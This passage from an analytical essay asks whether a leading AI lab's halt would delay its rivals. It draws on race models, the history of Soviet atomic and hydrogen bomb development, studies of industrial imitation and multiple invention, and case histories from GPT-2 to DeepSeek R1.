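These results can't show whether a leader's restraint matters more than a follower's, because the three labs are identical and the one that holds back is neither ahead nor behind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) doesn't answer the question either, because its two firms start level, advance at the same speed and earn profits by the same formula, so one gets ahead only when the other stops. The paper does show how a close rival can prolong a race. In one example, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two firms that are level would go on to about 3.5.

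### How much the leader would have to relax

The example with labs A, B and C, due to finish in months 12, 16 and 24, does have a leader.

Suppose B halts and A relaxes. For B's restraint to achieve as much as a halt by A, A's finish has to slip by its lead plus any help that B would lose if A halted:

| | Delay if A halts | A would have to finish in | A's speed would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
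| B never needed A's help | 4 months | month 16 | 75% |
| B loses six months of help | 10 months | month 22 | 55% |

These are large reductions. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, and A's supply of chips stays constant, A would have to cut the computing power it uses for research by 44% in the top row and 70% in the bottom row.

Gan's results give a rough idea of whether that is plausible. One lab's departure lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 27.7 months if the remaining labs become more dangerous, and to about 20 months if each lab's hazard stays fixed. Scaled in proportion, A's 12 months would become about 18.5 or 13.4. At 18.5 months, B's restraint achieves more than A's if B never needed A's help, but not if B loses six months of it. At 13.4 months, A's restraint achieves more in both cases.

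The smaller response seems more realistic, since one lab's departure shouldn't make another lab's models more dangerous. Even that response may be too large for A and B, because the labs in Gan's model are evenly matched, and patent-race models predict less pressure from a rival four months behind than from an equal one. But no model can rule out that a lab's managers fear a rival more than Gan's formula implies.

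A halt by C would probably achieve much less than a halt by B, because B would still be four months behind A.

A's halt changes the pressure on B. If B never needed A's help, it now leads C by eight months and may slow down, which would make the delay longer than four months. If B loses help that would have saved it six months, it is on course for month 22, only two months ahead of C. Patent-race models predict that B and C would then speed up, so the delay could be shorter than ten months.

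Race pressure may also depend on diffusion, the spread of discoveries between labs. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so the labs have no prize to race for and slow to the pace of the common rule. Real leaks are slower and less complete, but a leader still gains less from making discoveries early if they soon reach its rivals. Strong diffusion could therefore make the leader's restraint more valuable and the followers' restraint less so.

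### What the leader cannot see

A leader can relax in response to a follower's restraint only if it knows about that restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine what happens when firms hide their progress. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed, slower rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Both can avoid this risk by keeping pace with safety, but each is tempted to go faster and take business from the other.

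In the version with hidden progress, a new model stays secret for a fixed period before its developer releases it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race for that period before its rival notices. If the safe pace is half of full speed and models stay secret for six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the cheating firm keeps its lead.

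How much the length of secrecy matters depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a slow pace even if secrecy is brief, and when it is high enough, they can do so however long secrecy lasts. At risks in between, they can do so only if the secret period is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* contains a related result, in which firms may race forever if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, although they would have stopped if they had learned at once.

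The same delay weakens a trailing lab's influence on the leader. Suppose B halts in month 6 and normally releases its models six months after finishing them. A may still see B releasing new models until month 12. By then A has finished, and B's halt hasn't delayed it. B could announce its halt, but that would influence A only if A believed B wasn't still working in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. That would help B prove that it had stopped, which could persuade A to slow down. But a report showing that B was still running and only a month behind could make A hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts its precautions.

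In one outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader keeps to the safe pace while the follower races to catch up, and then both continue safely. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to cooperate once they are level. If the follower slows down while it is still behind, even without stopping, waiting becomes less attractive to the leader, which may decide to race instead.

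Whether the leader races can depend on what it expects its rival to do after catching up, even when the difference in profit is small. In one numerical example, a leader that expects its rival to keep racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting and 0.3448 by racing straight away, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would wait. A trailing lab might therefore influence the leader more with a believable promise about what it will do after catching up than by slowing down while it is still behind.

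## What earlier technologies show about proof that something works

Researchers can use models to calculate what a leader's halt would do if its followers depended on it heavily, but not to establish whether real followers do. The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen bomb in 1955, each after the United States had done so, and historians still disagree about how much American work helped it.

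### The atomic bomb

Soviet physicists led by Igor Kurchatov began working out how to build an atomic bomb in the middle of the Second World War. They had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who in 1944 joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summary of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Fuchs passed on key information about implosion, in which ordinary explosives compress the nuclear material until it detonates. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions. The Americans tested the bomb in secret in July 1945, but *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) notes that spies kept the Soviet Union well informed about the test too.

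Soviet intelligence therefore had strong evidence that the bomb worked before the Americans dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. Soviet physicists were already convinced, but Stalin did not commit the country's resources until the bomb had destroyed a city. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a directive that made the bomb the top national priority, according to an account in Physics Today. Similarly, researchers in an AI lab could believe in a method long before managers will pay for a large training run.

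Within days of Hiroshima, the US government also published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. The Soviets translated it carefully and tracked the changes between editions. The report left out many details of the bomb, but critics argued at the time that the general outline was more useful, because anyone who followed it would work out the details.

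The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The Nuclear Museum estimates that espionage saved the Soviets six months to two years. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that the spy Klaus Fuchs saved them one or perhaps two years. On these estimates, a Soviet programme without spies would have tested a bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951.

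That may seem a small saving of time, given that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, but the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the physics was the easier part. The Soviets were slowed most by a shortage of uranium, ruined heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians. An American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. A stolen design saves little time if the factories and the fuel aren't ready. Stalin overcame these obstacles by forcing the whole economy to serve the project, which is one reason many American forecasters were surprised.

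In Russia, the argument over credit for the Soviet bomb became bitter in the 1990s. Physics Today reported that it was partly about whether Russian science could achieve anything without borrowing from the West. In *The Khariton version*, an article written with Yuri Smirnov, the bomb's chief designer, Yuli Khariton, rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. Khariton had an obvious interest in saying so, but his answer is compatible with the estimates above, since Soviet physicists may have been able to design a bomb themselves and still have saved a year by copying one.

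A 1946 forecast somewhat supports the higher estimates of how much time spies saved. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country could build a bomb in about five years, or around 1951, and Gordin notes that such forecasts did not explicitly allow for espionage. If spies saved two years, the prediction was about right for a country that knew a bomb was possible but had to design its own. However, other forecasts ranged from two years to never, so one of them was likely to be close.

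The estimates of six months to two years cover only the time saved by what the spies supplied. They exclude whatever Stalin learned from Hiroshima, because they treat the American bomb and its use as given. Without an American bomb, the Soviet Union would have had neither the stolen design nor the event that led Stalin to fund a crash programme. The delay would therefore probably have been longer than estimated, but nobody can say by how much. Restraint by a leading AI lab may delay its closest rivals less, because they already have large budgets and need convincing only about particular methods.

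### The hydrogen bomb and the case for waiting

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and can be about a thousand times as powerful. American scientists had studied the idea at low priority for seven years when the Soviet atomic test made it urgent. In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

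The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but the majority thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within ten. The majority also wrote that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. Some people now make the same argument for restraint by the leading AI lab.

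President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. Within months, calculations showed that the design the Americans had been studying, the Super, would not work. It needed far too much tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and the fusion reaction would probably die out before it spread. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a design that worked, in which an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case compresses separate fusion fuel at the other. Both countries eventually adopted this two-stage design.

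| Date | Country | What it tested | Explosive power (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | First two-stage device, too heavy to use as a weapon | over 10 million |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Single-stage "layer cake" bomb | 400,000 |
| March 1954 | United States | Two-stage device suited to delivery by aircraft | 15 million |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb | 1.6 million |

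In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. He assumed that the Soviets would still have tested their layer cake in August 1953. American scientists would have detected fusion in that test, and the United States would have started its own crash programme. With faster computers and three more years of background research, it would have tested a two-stage bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

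In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested their hydrogen bomb on the same date as they actually did. York thought it more likely that, without an American example, they would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The United States would not have been in much danger in either case, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a design with the force of half a million tons of TNT, and because a country needs several years after its first test to build hydrogen bombs in large numbers.

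York was mainly interested in the military balance, but the same dates give an estimate of the delay. The last two rows, which are not York's, extend the argument to a case in which the United States never built the weapon.

| | First American two-stage test | First Soviet one | Delay before anyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | none |
| US waits, Soviets don't need its example | late 1955 to early 1956 | November 1955 | about 3 years |
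| US waits, Soviets need its example | late 1955 to early 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | about 3 years |
| US never builds one, Soviets don't need its example | never | November 1955 | about 3 years |
| US never builds one, Soviets need its example | never | 1957 or 1958 at the earliest | at least 4 to 6 years |

If the United States had waited and then responded, the delay would have been about three years however much the Soviets depended on American help, because the Americans would still have been among the first to finish. That dependence would have mattered much more if the United States had stopped for good. The delay would then have been the three-year American lead plus the one to three years that American help saved the Soviets. It could have been longer still, because York's dates of 1957 and 1958 allow for the Soviets learning from a late American test.

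York's late-start scenario also illustrates what can happen when a paused lab resumes. The United States would have begun its crash programme about 42 months late but finished 34 to 41 months late, because better computers would have saved one to eight months.

### Did the Soviets need the American test?

York thought the November 1952 test helped the Soviets. They learned from it that a much better design existed, and its radioactive fallout may have contained clues to that design.

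Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews that strong compression of the fuel was the key to the design, and that the Soviets had probably discovered this from the fallout of the American test, though he couldn't prove it. The explosion had turned heavy atoms into unusual isotopes, and a competent group could infer the compression from their proportions. The three years between the two countries' tests seemed about right for analysing the debris and building a bomb. Bethe also said that British scientists had got the idea the same way, from debris of the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had shared with them.

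There was also reason to doubt that the Soviets would find the design on their own. Bethe described its discovery as a series of accidents and wrote in 1952 that it would be a remarkable coincidence for work in Russia to follow a similar course.

Soviet records that became available later suggest that the Soviets did find the two-stage design for themselves. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, trace the idea to a January 1954 memo by Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov. A sketch in the memo shows a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a layer cake at the other. The Soviets had found that ordinary explosives couldn't compress a layer cake enough, so trying an atomic bomb was a natural next step. Even after they had their own design, they weren't sure that American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that if spies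 had supplied the secret, the security services would probably have said so later to discredit Sakharov, who had become a dissident.

This is good evidence against the fallout theory, since scientists who had found the answer in American debris would have had less reason to wonder how American bombs worked. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that the Soviets were helped by knowing such a bomb could be built. The January 1954 memo came 14 months after the American test, and by then they knew someone had produced an explosion many times larger than their own largest. Knowing this could have kept them looking for a better design without revealing what that design was.

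The Soviets tested the two-stage bomb 22 months after the memo, and the Americans had needed about 20 months from their own discovery, so nearly all of the three-year American lead came from having the idea sooner. With the atomic bomb, the Soviets had the design early but had to wait for uranium and factories. A follower can therefore lack equipment for one technology and ideas for the next, and its dependence on the leader may change just as quickly.

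Other countries' records are mixed. Bethe said France took much longer than China to build a hydrogen bomb, although France had been well ahead in atomic bombs and both countries knew that hydrogen bombs worked. He had no explanation for China's speed. Their shared knowledge that the bomb was feasible can't account for the difference.

Some of what the Soviets learned from the Americans was wrong. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, when the Super was still the leading design, and passed on detailed accounts of it. Bethe thought a programme based on this information would have failed, as the American one did. The Soviets studied a version of the Super, which they called the Tube, alongside the layer cake. Gan's diffusion term can only speed a follower up, but a follower may also copy the leader's mistakes.

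### What the follower did to the leader

The hydrogen bomb also supports the view that trailing competitors matter because they make the leader hurry. York says the American programme had produced no practical result in seven years. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 changed that within five months, and news of Fuchs's spying helped persuade Truman to expand the effort in March 1950. One of the American tests in 1951 was a direct response to the Soviet test, and Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for that American test.

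If the Soviets had held back their atomic bomb in 1949, the hydrogen bomb might have arrived years later, even though the Soviets were behind. York's alternative history also relies on the Americans reacting to a Soviet test, since the test of August 1953 restarts the American programme. In both cases the follower influenced the leader by demonstrating a new capability. A trailing lab that demonstrated nothing new might have less effect.

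*Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the race to build the bomb with the race between AI labs, citing the importance of secrets, leaks from the leader and the shortage of computing power. But two conditions that made waiting fairly safe for the United States are missing in AI. American scientists could detect a Soviet test from its fallout, and they even worked out that the bomb tested in August 1953 had only one stage, whereas a lab can train a model without any outsider noticing. The United States also had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack if it fell behind, while an AI lab that falls behind its rivals has no comparable protection.

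### How fast firms copy one another

Economists have studied many more cases of imitation in ordinary industry. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined 48 new products: 19 from chemical firms, 16 from drug firms, ten from electronics firms and three from machinery firms. Rivals had already copied 34 of them. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it had, and took about 70% as long.

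A 30% time saving, about seven months on a two-year project, is much less help than Gan's model assumes. In Gan's terms, a follower with that saving gets roughly 30% of its progress from the leader, compared with 81% for China in the model. Because that help would fade only gradually after the leader halted, the follower would take about 7.1 months to close a six-month lead, according to Gan's catch-up formula.

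The saving may overstate the value of proof alone, because the copiers could buy the finished product and take it apart. It may also understate that value, because the researchers measured a copier's time from the start of its applied research. They left out the earlier period, when the copier might never have begun without a rival's example. Hiroshima mattered most to the Soviet programme at that stage. The comparison also assumes that the copier, working alone, would have been as fast as the original developer.

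A follower benefits only if information reaches it in time. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

At that speed, leaks would barely help a trailing lab in a close race. In the earlier example, lab A succeeds in month 12 and lab B could finish alone in month 22. If the details took a year to leak, they would reach B in month 24, two months after it could have finished without them. When labs are only months apart, the leader can save its followers much time only through faster channels, such as announcements, published papers and public models. A lab can also close these channels by itself more easily than any others.

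### When several people invent the same thing

Many inventions had more than one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents within hours of each other, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed the jet engine independently in the 1930s. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made at roughly the same time. They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention are in place, someone will make it.

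In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases and argued that even a discovery made by one person would usually have been made by someone else if the first discoverer had not published. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, part of Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about being first. They would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close.

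If Merton was right, the absence of a pioneer delays a discovery only until the next person makes it. For AI labs, that would mean the followers would lose little or no help if the leader halted, and the halt would delay progress only by the length of the leader's lead.

But the lists cannot establish this, because Ogburn, Thomas and Merton looked for cases with several inventors rather than taking a sample of all inventions and counting how many had a second inventor close behind. The 148 shared inventions would be about half of the total if there were 300 comparable inventions in the period, but only about one in twenty if there were 3,000. The lists also leave out any invention that failed to appear because its only likely inventor did something else.

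"At the same time" is also a loose standard. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* says that most of the 148 cases fell within the same decade. Ten years is short in the history of technology but very long for a lab deciding whether to pause. The commenter who thought a halt by three leading labs would delay AGI by 5 to 10 years could accept all of those cases without changing that estimate.

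It can also be hard to tell whether two people had the same idea independently. The Soviet and American two-stage bombs count as one invention if the idea is defined as compressing fusion fuel with radiation from an atomic bomb, but they look more different if the description includes the earlier "layer cake" design that led the Soviets to it. Even a second inventor who never saw the first one's work may have heard that it succeeded.

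The lists record who had an idea but not who was willing to pay for it. That omission matters more for a frontier AI model than for a telephone, which one person could build in a workshop. The commenter who cited o1 claimed that OpenAI's success changed what other labs would fund. Refuting that claim would require evidence that another lab had already decided to fund the work on a large scale before it knew of OpenAI's success, not just more examples of researchers who had the same idea.

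## Case histories: language models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

Four OpenAI releases, including o1, are better evidence than bombs or telephones of whether a leader's success changes what other labs will fund. All four are based on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI disclosed different information with each release, and its rivals took between ten weeks and two years to match each one.

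### GPT-2: a withheld model and a published paper

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abusive posts. OpenAI at first released only the smallest of the four versions it had trained, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study misuse and other people time to prepare.

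When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published a paper describing the models' design, their test scores and the source of the training text, which was web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Rivals lacked the larger models, the training code and the exact data, but they already knew that such models could be built.

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI began work on a similar model in April and finished it in late May. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, reports that this team also held back its largest model, sharing it only with researchers who emailed to ask for it. But the team published its training code.

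In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy describes trying to copy the largest GPT-2 as an undergraduate in Munich with no experience of Transformers, the kind of neural network behind it. The work took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, on chips that Google lent for free. OpenAI's paper left out some of the training settings and how the text had been prepared, so Leahy had to guess them. The copy matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse, as Leahy conceded in an *Addendum*. After talking to other researchers, Leahy decided not to release it.

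In August, two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, did release a copy. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) put the computing, which Google again supplied, at about $50,000 and reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most tests. The students had adapted the Washington team's code, so a follower that withheld its own best model still helped somebody else publish one.

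Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Shevlane counts this as a partial success because several other companies also withheld similar models. One of them, AI21 Labs, did so out of respect for OpenAI's judgment, even though it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger.

By August 2019, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI listed NVIDIA's model in a timeline that month and said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding the model delayed its public release but did not slow the labs that could train their own.

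Complete silence might have gained more time, but probably not much. In a January 2019 post, Google researchers had described a related design and named writing realistic, long articles as a possible use. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this post influenced the release plan, because the company assumed Google would soon produce the same capability and publish it as usual. Outside researchers also complained that GPT-2 was ordinary work for the field. But NVIDIA and the students were deliberately following GPT-2's design, so their speed doesn't show how soon they would have tried it on their own.

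Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums and found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. They attributed this interest to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement that the model could be dangerous, and it had declined by mid-May. By November they accepted that motivated people could replicate the model anyway, since OpenAI had already described it.

### GPT-3: seven months for one rival, two years for a copy

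OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never published the model itself, but from June it let approved users send requests to it over the internet. Rivals could read about the method and see the results, but they had to train their own version.

Ben Cottier traced how other labs came to build models like GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). Cottier studied nine models closely and surveyed others, using papers and correspondence with researchers to estimate when each lab finished its model, how much it spent and what had helped it. A model counted as GPT-3-like if it predicted text and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total.

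| Model | Lab | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | finished December 2020 | 7 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | announced May 2021 | 12 |
| PaLM | Google | finished around late 2021 | about 18 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | announced May 2022 | 23 |

DeepMind did not disclose Gopher for a year, so the public saw no rival of GPT-3's size until Naver's HyperCLOVA. Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3.

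Computing power was the main thing most followers lacked. The average project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. Waiting made copying cheaper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI used $49 million worth of computing on GPT-3, including failed attempts and experiments, and that Meta used $6 million worth on its copy, partly because it had newer chips.

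DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's judgment, they were held back because they hadn't realized how useful large language models were and how predictably they improved with size. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before the GPT-3 paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This supports the idea that a leader's example frees up money at its closest rivals, although DeepMind had already started.

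Cottier ranks publicity as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity. It wrote a deliberately dull paper, published no blog post with it and, by Cottier's estimate, delayed it by four months. The public took little notice for about six weeks, until July, when users began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software and tweets about it rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours. But specialists at DeepMind could find the paper without Twitter, and Cottier could not separate the effect of publicity from the effects of publication or inside knowledge.

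Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Cottier first estimated when people would have expected a model that took as much computing to train. The average trend implied a date 25 months after GPT-3's, the same trend adjusted for unusually large projects implied two months, and a researcher's remark suggested 12. The average of these estimates, weighted 30%, 50% and 20%, is 11 months. Cottier reduced this to six, partly because a former Google engineer had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising.

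Cottier also uses six months as the time another lab would have taken to make the same discovery if OpenAI had published nothing. Counted from May 2020, that seems too short, because it would put a rival model in November 2020, a month before DeepMind finished Gopher, even though DeepMind had GPT-3 to learn from. It makes more sense to add the six months to DeepMind's seven, which gives 13 months without OpenAI's example. The example would then have saved six of the 13 months, or 46%. That saving is larger than the 30% that Mansfield and colleagues found among industrial copiers, but well short of the 81% in Gan's model.

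Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, 14 months before DeepMind finished Gopher. By the same figures, stopping just before then would have delayed the first model of this quality by roughly 20 months, 14 because of OpenAI's lead and six because DeepMind would not have had GPT-3 to learn from. Cottier's range for the value of that help puts the total delay between 15 and 32 months. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and told nobody, it would have delayed DeepMind by only about six months.

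OpenAI may also have influenced DeepMind through Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and brought a memo arguing for larger language models.

### Would anyone else have scaled up so soon?

Some critics of OpenAI think it brought products like ChatGPT forward by several years. Their best evidence comes from Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of the company. Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, proposed training GPT-3 on 10,000 chips at once, when other researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. After GPT-3, Google's research head urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders declined. Meta's leaders weren't interested either. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for such a project without clearly explaining what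 it would be good for.

But Google was already spending heavily. Its chatbot Meena, announced four months before GPT-3, took about a third as much computing to train. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, a year after GPT-2. The largest models of this kind had grown about elevenfold in that year. At that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of January 2021, eight months after OpenAI published its paper. This extrapolation uses only two models, but it agrees fairly well with Cottier's six months.

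Hao and Cottier are partly measuring different things. In 2020 and 2021, Google and DeepMind each trained one large model, which they could do without reorganizing the company around it. Cottier's estimate concerns those models, while Hao's evidence is mostly about the much larger sums companies committed after ChatGPT.

The answer also depends on when OpenAI would have stopped. NVIDIA modelled its 8.3-billion-parameter model on GPT-2. If OpenAI had halted in 2018, NVIDIA would not have had GPT-2 as an example either, and the trend towards larger models might have been slower. Google would still have had the Transformer, which its researchers invented in 2017 and OpenAI used for GPT-2. So OpenAI was itself a follower that depended on a leader's publications, and a halt by Google in 2017 might have delayed GPT-3 more than a halt by DeepMind in 2019.

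### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google described its chatbot Meena in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. As Shevlane recounts, its researchers declined to release the model, citing safety and bias. Google showed a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and kept that private too, apart from a limited public trial in August 2022. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Amodei and other former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

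OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model was only a modest improvement on ones OpenAI's customers could already use, but anyone could talk to ChatGPT for free. According to one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users two months later. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had hurried it out in about two weeks because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. The rivals best placed to do so were holding back, but OpenAI couldn't count on them to continue.

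Google's managers declared a "code red". By the end of March 2023, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu had launched chatbots, and in April Google announced it would merge its two AI labs. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models enthusiastically only at this point.

Both sides can cite this case. Restraint by capable labs postponed the demonstration that set off the spending. ChatGPT came out eighteen months after Google announced LaMDA and about seven months after Anthropic built the first Claude. During that time, investors and most executives had no popular product to react to. But the delay ended as soon as one lab decided to release. Google's restraint had given OpenAI the chance to go first, as people who doubt the value of unilateral restraint would predict.

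The restraint also did little to delay the underlying capability. Google and Anthropic could launch chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release because they had already built them. If they had stopped their research instead of withholding the results, ChatGPT would still have appeared, but its first competitors would have taken longer.

Google could not hold back everything it knew. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. It attracted users but didn't cause a code red at Google. Meta had released a chatbot that August, to little effect. Rivals reorganized only after a product had become too popular to ignore, so being first to release might not have been enough to make them do so.

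If OpenAI had withheld ChatGPT, the world would probably have gained little time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. That release would probably have had a similar effect on rivals. The labs already competing had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the meantime. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, which might have delayed regulation. The gain could have been larger if OpenAI had withheld GPT-4 as well, but its size would then have depended on how long the best systems from Google, Anthropic and Character.AI stayed private or unpopular.

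### o1 and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that the full model solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. It published graphs showing that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the method, and it hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

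On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek previewed a similar model. Alibaba followed about a week later and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on a mathematics competition. It made the model available for anyone to download and published a paper explaining how to train it.

These models were released close together, which suggests that o1 led other labs to redirect effort toward reasoning models. Several labs had known for years that models do better when they write out their reasoning, but none of the labs that followed OpenAI had released a general model like o1 before then. DeepSeek's R1 paper says o1 was the first to improve results by lengthening the reasoning, and describes how to do this effectively as an open question for other researchers.

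Another DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath*, shows what the lab thought before o1. Published in February 2024, it introduced the algorithm that the lab later used for R1. The model answers each question many times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. But when the model had many tries at each question, the training did not increase the number of questions it could solve at least once. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning was making right answers more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental ability. A manager who read that in the spring of 2024 would have had little reason to make the method a priority.

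For R1, DeepSeek applied the same algorithm to a much larger model. In the first experiment, R1-Zero, the model's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek reported in a later version of the paper, published in Nature, that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000 and that the R1-Zero run took 198 hours on 512 chips. The lab had known the algorithm for seven months when o1 appeared, and the run took little more than a week, so a lack of chips for the run can't explain why DeepSeek didn't already have such a model.

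DeepSeek may have lacked a good enough base model, however. The Nature paper reports that similar training on smaller models had produced little improvement on competition problems, and DeepSeek released V3, the large model underneath R1, only in December 2024. If the base model was the obstacle, DeepSeek would have built an o1-like model after V3 even if OpenAI had never announced one. But its researchers still had to decide whether to spend more on a method that had failed on small models, and by then they knew that OpenAI had made something similar work.

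Other evidence that DeepSeek and its competitors were already on this path is fairly strong:

- In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on a large scale, had helped to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal standard. It worked with formal proofs instead of ordinary language.
- In August 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind and Berkeley published a study of how to spend extra computing while a model answers a question. DeepSeek published a theorem-proving model that month that also used reinforcement learning.
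- In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found that this kind of training greatly improved performance.
- Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

Amodei was arguing at the time that DeepSeek's success was unremarkable, so his account is less persuasive than Chen's. Neither account shows how much money the followers had committed before September. AlphaProof comes closest to showing such a commitment, because Google DeepMind had clearly paid for a large project, but it was not a general reasoning model.

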